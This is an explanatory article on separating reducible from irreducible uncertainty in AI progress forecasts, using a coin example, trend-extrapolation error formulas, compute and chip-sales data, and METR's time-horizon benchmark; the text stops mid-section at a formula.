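# Reducible and Irreducible Uncertainty in Forecasts of AI Progress

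## What does it mean to call uncertainty about AI progress reducible?

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work, although forecasters define it differently. Researchers make these forecasts by extending trends in computing power and test scores, building mathematical models, surveying experts and running forecasting contests. Their dates differ by decades, partly because nobody has yet measured certain things well and partly because the events and decisions that will determine how fast AI progresses have not happened.

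Two forecasters who appeared together in November 2026 illustrate the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, and Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to their host, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Those milestones are not quite the same, but the two also disagree about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil traces the difference to a single crux, a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on a larger one. The crux is whether better AIs will use a fixed pool of computing power so much more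 efficiently that each advance in AI research leads to the next through many rounds of improvement, which forecasters call a software-only singularity.

Two forecasters who disagree about AI progress might come to agree if they had a better measurement or could see records inside the AI companies. Or they may agree only after watching for two more years, or only once governments have decided whether to slow the technology down. Access to the same data is probably not enough on its own. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers at the institute, which tracks trends in AI, compare dates for major milestones that differ by factors of two or three.

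### A coin of unknown bias

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) helped to standardize the usual division of uncertainty into two kinds. Reducible uncertainty, also called epistemic, comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more data or better analysis. Irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatory or aleatoric, would remain even if the forecaster knew everything knowable at the time of the forecast. A weather forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% is uncertain about whether it will rain, while one who guesses 20% from very little data is largely uncertain about whether 20% is the right probability.

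Predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias involves both reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Each toss gives some information about the bias, and after enough tosses the forecaster knows it almost exactly but still can't be sure how the next toss will land. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to show that, as tosses accumulate, uncertainty about the bias can fall to zero while the total randomness in the record of tosses grows without limit.

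The law of total variance puts numbers on the split. Let Y equal 1 if the next toss lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let θ (theta) be the coin's probability of heads. Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Then

V[Y] = E[V(Y|θ)] + V[E(Y|θ)]

where V stands for variance, E for an average, and the vertical bar for "given". The term E[V(Y|θ)] is the variance that would remain if somebody told the forecaster the true bias, averaged over all the biases the forecaster thinks possible. This is the irreducible part. The term V[E(Y|θ)] is the variance of the forecast itself as θ ranges over those possible biases, and this is the reducible part. (Applied to a survey, the same equation separates disagreement between experts from the doubt that each expert reports.)

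For a coin, E(Y|θ) is θ and V(Y|θ) is θ(1−θ), so the law becomes V[Y] = E[θ(1−θ)] + V[θ]. If the forecaster starts out regarding every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the irreducible part is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the reducible part is 1/12, and the total is 1/4. Tossing the coin and updating by Bayes' rule changes these figures as follows.

| Tosses seen | Irreducible part | Reducible part | Total | Reducible share |
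|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 33% |
| 10, with 7 heads | 0.205 | 0.017 | 0.222 | 8% |
| 100, with 70 heads | 0.209 | 0.002 | 0.212 | 1% |

The reducible part almost disappears, but the total falls only from 0.250 to 0.212, so a hundred tosses make the next one barely more predictable. The irreducible column rises because the forecaster at first had to average over every possible coin, including very lopsided ones whose tosses are easy to predict, and the evidence then pointed to a coin fairly close to even. A forecaster who does not know the coin's bias therefore cannot be sure how much irreducible uncertainty there is.

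A forecast of 50% can reflect reducible uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty, or both. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the outcome of a fair coin toss has a variance of 1/4, all of it irreducible. The variance is also 1/4 for a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, but seeing the result of one toss removes all of it.

The proportions also depend on the question. If the forecaster who has seen no tosses must predict the number of heads in the next 100, the irreducible part of the variance is 100 × 1/6, or about 17, and the reducible part is 100² × 1/12, or about 833. Ignorance of the bias accounts for 98% of the variance here, up from a third for one toss, because the luck of separate tosses partly cancels out while a mistake about the bias repeats every time. Similarly, the error from an uncertain growth rate in AI builds up the further ahead the forecast looks.

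### The boundary moves

People can easily agree on which uncertainty is reducible in the coin example, but in most real cases the answer depends on the model, the date and the observer.

The model matters because a forecaster can only learn what the model can represent. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, gives the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Unlimited data would not remove the error from this mismatch, so some researchers class it as irreducible. Others class it as reducible because a more flexible model would remove it. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded from cases like these that modellers choose the label themselves, to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

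The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also shifts with time. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, observe that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Information that nobody could have at the longer lead time becomes available later. AI forecasts can shift for the same reason within weeks. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes moving from an estimate of "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting superintelligence by 2030, based on about three months of evidence and argument.

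Uncertainty also depends on the observer. When a coin has landed under somebody's hand, a person who peeks knows the result, while everyone else still has a 50% forecast. Much of the evidence on AI progress is likewise visible to only some people. The evaluation organisation METR spent part of 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Even with access, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted material.

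### Is a two-way split too coarse?

Several authors have argued that two categories are not enough for all the ways researchers use them. In a longer version of their paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) show that the machine-learning literature uses "aleatoric" for several distinct quantities, including the noise in the data and the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data. These can differ, as they do for the coin. In place of the two labels, they propose calculating reducible uncertainty as the forecaster's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited new data. The result depends on the loss function (how the forecaster scores errors), the method of learning from data, and the policy for collecting it, all of which the forecaster must specify.

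Changing only the loss function changes how much of the uncertainty about the coin is reducible. Under squared error, the natural measure of uncertainty is variance, and a third of it is reducible before the first toss. Under a logarithmic penalty, which is common for probability forecasts, the natural measure is entropy, and about 28% of it is reducible.

How data are collected can matter far more than how much is collected, as Young (2026) proves with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin has already landed. Readings at place A are unrelated coin flips, while a reading at place B gives the hidden result. A forecaster who wants to predict the reading at B but gathers data only at A will learn nothing, however many readings they take, while a single reading at B settles the matter. The forecaster's uncertainty is plainly a lack of knowledge, yet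 more data from A never reduces it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way of getting data. Mixing the sources helps only slowly. If one reading in a thousand comes from B, a forecaster with 500 readings still has a 61% chance of having seen none from there.

The dispute over a software-only singularity may well be like this. Past data come from AI progress under human researchers, so they are only weak evidence about what happens when AIs do the research. A company that has automated much of its research would be much closer to place B.

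Yan and Rahal argue that "irreducible" always depends on the information available. They divide reducible error into error from the wrong model, from badly measured inputs and from a badly measured outcome. All three have counterparts in AI forecasting, where the shape of the growth curve is in doubt, companies keep key inputs private and the milestone itself may be vague. The error that remained after all three were eliminated would be truly irreducible, but nobody can tell when that point has come. Yan and Rahal therefore regard claims that an outcome is unpredictable as premature. It is equally impossible to show that a wide range of dates in an AI forecast will one day narrow.

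Other authors add a third kind of uncertainty, doubt about the model itself. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) calls it frame or ontological uncertainty. The paper is a review that draws on older work in engineering and statistics, and Fauriat produced its prose with a language model. An analyst must choose which variables and categories to include before calculating anything, and whatever the analyst leaves out does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all". Fauriat illustrates this with the philosophers' turkey, which grows more confident each morning that it will be fed and is most confident the day before it is killed for the holiday.

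In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. They then looked for the fault in both the model's input values and its design, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

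Their search covered two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a quantity inside a model, such as a growth rate. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which model, or which shape of curve, is right. Structural uncertainty is still reducible in the sense of the coin example, because it comes from missing knowledge, but feeding more data into the same wrong model will not reduce it.

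None of these critics shows that the distinction is useless. The ICLR Blogposts article recommends keeping both words if authors specify what they mean by them. Bickford Smith and colleagues see a clear use for the distinction in deciding which data to collect next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It does matter to someone who can pay for a measurement or postpone the decision, as most governments and companies that consult AI forecasts can. Research is worth funding if the uncertainty is reducible; otherwise, the money is better spent on plans that hold up across a range of dates.

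### How forecasters state a date

A careful AI forecast is a probability distribution over dates, which forecasters usually summarise with a few percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which that chance reaches 50%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives such distributions for a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

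| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three forecasters work together and share a model. Their earliest plausible dates fall within five months of one another, their medians span just over two years, and their 90th percentiles span forty years. They disagree about how long the wait could be if the fast scenario fails, and quoting only their medians would hide most of that disagreement.

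A single forecast year can also mislead when readers don't know whether it is the most likely year or the median. Many readers took *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, as a simple forecast of AGI in 2027. In a later note in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates can make the median later than the most likely year. It also makes variance awkward to use, since the arrival date of a milestone that may never arrive has no finite variance. The law of total variance is easier to apply to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives before 2031.

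Milestone definitions matter just as much, because two people who seem to disagree about a date may be forecasting different events. By November 2026 everyone who wrote the later AI Futures Project forecast expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to the world's best human researchers working without AI. For a broader milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, they put the chance of arrival before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people mean by AI timelines, ranging from the first system with a given ability, through AI taking over AI research, to human extinction.

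The August and November forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if their assumptions are true. The August distributions assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The percentiles in both leave out the possibility of a pause, so a forecast that allowed for one would have later dates.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

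Many AI forecasts start from inputs such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers also find better methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these savings, including those from better algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance.

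Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with the efficiency of the training method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it with a curve that plots ability against training compute. A more efficient method shifts the curve to the left, because each level of ability now takes less compute. If a new method needs a third of the operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations reaches a level that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ with the old method. Effective compute is this saving factor, 3, multiplied by the training compute actually used. The definition works cleanly if the saving is the same at every level of ability. If a method saves more at large scale than at small, no single factor describes the saving, and the estimate depends on the scale at which the researcher measures it.

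Outsiders may not know even how much compute was used to train a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. An outsider who overestimates the compute used to train a model of known ability will underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor.

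### Four sorts of uncertainty

It helps to sort the open questions about AI progress by what would answer them, because the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty leaves out who knows what and when.

| Sort | What would settle it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable now | A better experiment or data set | How much AI speeds up software engineers today |
| Known only to insiders | Disclosure, or access for outside evaluators | How much compute a company used to train a given model |
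| Settled by waiting | Observations that do not exist yet | Whether AI research keeps accelerating once AIs do most of it |
| Dependent on events and choices | The event or decision itself | Whether governments or companies slow development |

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, belongs in the first row. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believed this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. They also cite an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4, which is probably too high. An experiment that avoided both biases could narrow this range now.

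Questions can leave the second row whenever a company publishes the relevant data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had already published the equivalent for OpenAI. Companies rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute.

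Questions in the first two rows are reducible at the date of the forecast, because somebody could already answer them. Those in the other two rows are irreducible at that date. Whether automated research keeps accelerating may depend on facts that are already fixed, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but the evidence for those facts does not exist yet. The decision to slow down is a contingency, meaning that the outcome depends on events or decisions that have not happened yet, so there is no existing fact to discover. The main question on which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree falls mostly in the third row, so evidence from the next few years could lead them to agree. A pause could change the dates for both of them without showing which one had been right.

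## How much of the error in projecting a compute trend is noise?

Computing power is one of the best-measured inputs to AI progress, so it is a good case for quantifying reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The simplest way to forecast it is to assume that its past growth rate will continue. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how large the errors of such a forecast should be and tests the result against the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer.

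### Deriving the error

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. This is a general version of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. On a logarithmic scale the cost then falls along a straight line, with some scatter around it. A forecaster could treat each deviation as temporary, so that the cost returns to the line the next year. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, in which every deviation lasts:

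y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A shortage that raises the cost this year also raises the starting point for every later year. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the straight line, especially at short lead times.

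Suppose a forecaster has seen m yearly changes in cost and wants to predict the cost τ (tau) years ahead. The natural estimate of the drift is the average of those m changes, μ̂, so the forecast is y(t) + τμ̂. The actual cost will be y(t) + τμ plus the τ shocks that arrive in the meantime. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + [n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)]

The first term comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that repeats every year. An average of m independent changes, each with variance K², has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. The second term is a sum of τ independent shocks, with a variance of K²τ. Only past shocks distort the drift estimate and only future shocks enter the second term, so the two variances simply add up:

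expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. Farmer and Lafond divide the error by this estimate so that they can compare calm technologies with volatile ones. Because the estimate is itself uncertain, the average rises by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3):

normalised squared error = (m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor is 2 for five yearly changes and 1.3 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the record gets longer. It multiplies both terms equally, so it does not affect their shares.

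The τ term is noise, which is irreducible within this model because it remains even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. The τ²/m term is parameter uncertainty and shrinks as m grows. Noise therefore makes up m/(m+τ) of the squared error. For a forecaster with ten yearly changes, the shares are as follows.

| Lead time in years (τ) | Noise (τ) | Drift error (τ²/10) | Normalised squared error | Noise share |
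|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 25.7 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 77.1 | 33% |

The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the lead time equals the length of the record. At longer lead times, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. That part is reducible, but it shrinks slowly. The drift estimate is the average yearly change, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. Monthly figures would therefore improve the estimate of K but leave the drift just as uncertain. The drift estimate improves only as the record gets longer, so a forecaster with ten years of data must wait another ten to halve the drift term at a given lead time.

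Farmer and Lafond's method uses only past costs, and they expect that data on production, patents and research spending would improve its forecasts.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They forecast from past dates, using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. For the rest, they based each forecast on only five yearly changes in cost and tried every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

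The errors grew with lead time in the pattern the formula predicts. They also shrank as the record behind each forecast lengthened, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tried, as one would expect if each technology had a fairly stable drift. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond found that this was because shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they let each year's change include a fraction of the previous year's shock, a fraction of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all lead times. Autocorrelation increases the noise and the drift error by nearly the same factor, so the shares in the table hardly change.

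Some of the cost histories contain clear breaks, where the trend changes. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but their hindcasts ran across them, so the measured errors include their effects. They concluded that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. The fraction of 0.63 probably also partly reflects the breaks, since the individual histories suggest a value nearer 0.25, which the test rejected.

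The result may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, which no forecaster at the time could have done. They excluded nuclear electricity, for example, whose cost rose. At lead times beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this.

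Faster-improving technologies were also noisier. In logarithmic terms, the cost of milk in the United States fell by about 0.02 a year, with noise, K, of 0.02. The cost of computer memory fell by 0.45 a year with a K of 0.38, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 with a K of 0.83. Across all 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond had no firm explanation. Investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

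Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic range can be. Panel prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Even with 33 yearly changes to base the forecast on, there was still about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) later extended the method in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* by replacing time with cumulative production, on the idea that costs fall as producers gain experience. They tested this on 51 products and technologies and explained why the results often resemble those of a simple exponential in time. If production grows at a steady rate, the two methods give nearly the same line. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such models from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford and closes with a research agenda.

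### AI compute is not a cost series

Any error in projecting compute carries through to an AI timeline model that uses the projection as an input, as happened with Bio Anchors, an influential model from 2020. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on costs, so it may not apply directly to AI compute, which also depends on spending. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and most of that growth came from bigger budgets.

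The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent on chips multiplied by their performance per dollar. Performance per dollar, which Epoch AI has calculated for every quarter since 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to a cost series and may well behave like the technologies in the hindcasts. Spending is different because it reflects the decisions of a few large companies.

Spending also can't grow at a constant rate forever, although a cost can fall by the same percentage for a very long time. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rises from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would take the yearly bill from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy. The drift must therefore change eventually, but forecasters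 don't know when, and the formula has no term for that. This structural uncertainty may matter more than noise and drift error combined at lead times of more than a few years.

In 2024, Epoch AI tested whether training compute had grown at a steady exponential rate or had instead accelerated suddenly, jumped in level or grown hyperbolically, with the growth rate itself rising. None of the alternatives fitted robustly better than steady exponential growth, but the data could not rule out an acceleration. For the ten largest models at any time, growth averaged 5.3-fold a year up to May 2024 and had slowed. These figures rest on outside estimates, which Kaplan has said have usually been too high for Anthropic's models, and that is a reason not to read much into small changes of slope.

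### Did growth slow after 2023?

Chip sales give a cleaner record than training runs because chipmakers report their revenue. Epoch AI estimates how many chips are sold and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit calculations per second. It found that, on this measure, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

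Those two numbers hide a more gradual change. Adding up the Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates gives these totals.

| Quarter | Computing power sold (H100-equivalents) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | 1.28× |
| Q2 2023 | 245,000 | 2.10× |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 1.61× |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 1.36× |
| Q1 2024 | 693,000 | 1.30× |
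| Q2 2024 | 824,000 | 1.19× |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015,000 | 1.23× |

The estimates themselves are uncertain, ranging from 216,000 to 535,000 units for one of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2024. Unlike a shock, this kind of error does not last, because overestimating one quarter makes the next quarter's growth look too low.

The slowdown has at least three possible explanations. The first is noise, with a run of positive shocks in 2023 around an unchanged drift. The second is a new drift, with demand jumping after the release of ChatGPT and then growing more slowly. The third is a supply limit, with buyers wanting more chips than manufacturers could make.

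Independent shocks would rarely produce so steady a decline, from 2.10 to 1.19 in four steps. Strongly autocorrelated shocks or a changing drift could, but the two are hard to separate with only seven quarterly changes. Epoch AI's longer record helps somewhat. Its earlier work estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. This estimate covers installed chips instead of new sales, but it suggests that growth returned to roughly its earlier pace. The extra computing power sold in 2023 did not disappear afterwards. A random walk behaves the same way, with the level staying higher after the growth rate recovers.

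The forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster interprets 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from mid-2026, they will be about 25 times higher at the end of 2029. The formula gives a range around that figure, based on two and a half years of data and a lead time of three and a half years. The table shows the range within one standard deviation either way, which should contain the outcome about two times in three.

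| Basis for the noise | K per year | Sales at the end of 2029, as a multiple of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The three quarters of 2024 above | 0.09 | 19 to 32 |
| All seven quarterly changes above | 0.40 | 8 to 79 |
| The rule from Farmer and Lafond's cost series | 0.72 | 3 to 200 |

The first row applies if 2023 was a one-off change of drift, and the second if it was noise. These calculations are rough because they treat K as known and the shocks as independent, which both make the ranges too narrow, and because the first row is based on three numbers. In every row, noise accounts for about 42% of the squared error and uncertainty about the drift for the other 58%, because those shares depend only on the length of the record and the lead time. A possible ceiling on growth adds further uncertainty.

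A single good quarter can still move the estimated trend. The chips Google designs with Broadcom provided twice as much new computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, while steady 2.5-fold yearly growth would mean a quarterly rise of about 26%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list this jump among the things that helped the overall trend.

Forecasters can also mistake a change of measure for a change of trend. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that global computing capacity was doubling every seven months, and in October that new capacity was doubling every nine. The first figure describes the total stock of chips since 2022, which still reflects the 2023 surge, and the second describes new sales since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and its latest yearly figure is 2.6-fold. That is still faster than the 2.25-fold yearly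 growth that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 for the period until the end of 2027, although the two projects may convert chips into H100-equivalents slightly differently.

### Telling a supply limit from weaker demand

Sales figures alone can't show whether buyers or suppliers are holding growth back, because sales slow down in both cases. Prices can help. If buyers lose interest, chips become cheaper to rent and suppliers cut their orders. If factories can't keep up, rents and waiting times rise.

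Most of the evidence from 2026 points to supply as the limit on AI chip sales. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, compared trends in the world's capacity to run AI models with demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and demand appeared to be growing much faster. Demand for AI chips was still outrunning supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In 2025 the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, rather than the processors themselves. The limit rises as suppliers build more factories, at a rate that depends on decisions they made a few years earlier.

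It is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales from it by the end of its July quarter. The next few quarters of results will therefore be unusually informative. A jump in growth once Rubin sales appear would support the lull explanation, while steady or falling growth would point to a lower drift. Nvidia and its suppliers already know part of the answer from their order books, so a good deal of what looks like noise to outsiders is not noise to them.

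### Power, chips and money

Current trends might run into limits by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems and finds that the computing performance of the largest ones doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled every 13 months and their hardware costs every year. Epoch AI calculates that if those trends hold, the largest system in 2030 will need about 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. All the world's AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York State, so a single site would use a substantial fraction of today's total.

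Some compute trends can't continue together. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new chips. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If a company held a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it within five years. It would have to slow to near the industry's pace long before then. The leading companies' growth rates are therefore a poor guide to compute after about 2030, and the industry-wide trend is a better one.

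Money may be the tightest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they can increase spending faster than their cash flow grows only by borrowing, raising money from investors or drawing down savings, and the fall in AI share prices in the autumn of 2026 made it less certain that investors would be willing to fund them.

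Epoch AI has also argued that growth is likely to slow because companies that can't be sure of a return will build in stages, seeing how much their products earn before deciding on the next stage. Larger projects take longer to plan and build, so each stage takes longer than the one before. The argument is plausible, but it came before the most recent growth, and AI companies' revenue has since given them more reason to build quickly.

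The three limits require different kinds of evidence. A forecaster can estimate packaging and memory output, or the gigawatts under construction, from existing factory plans and power contracts. Investors have not yet decided whether to pay for the next round, so analysing the chip data more closely won't reveal what they will do.

Slower growth in compute would probably slow progress in what AI can do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Using a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon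 would take twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues consider it unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. Their model assumes that a software-only singularity can't happen, so it can't be used to help settle the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If AIs do become much better at using a fixed pool of chips, a slowdown in compute would delay progress by less than the model implies.

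## What can a benchmark trend tell us about a later milestone?

A forecaster who projects compute still has to work out what AI will be able to do with it. Many forecasters skip that step and extrapolate test scores instead, most often METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that an AI can complete. Most benchmark scores are percentages and stop at 100, but task length has no upper limit, so a forecaster can pick a length, such as a month of work, and estimate when AI will reach it.

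### How METR measures time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version released in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

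Each AI then attempts each task about six times. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the 50% time horizon the log-odds of success are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% time horizon the odds of success are four to one, so log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

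A time horizon describes how hard a task is, but people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of the uncertainty about whether an AI can do a particular task is therefore reducible, since a single trial usually settles it.

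The 50% time horizon has grown greatly since 2023. The first four rows below are METR's January estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
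| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In November, METR's staff updated the series with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

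### From a working week to a working year

If the time horizon doubles every D months, the time needed to get from a current level H₀ to a target H* is

months = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

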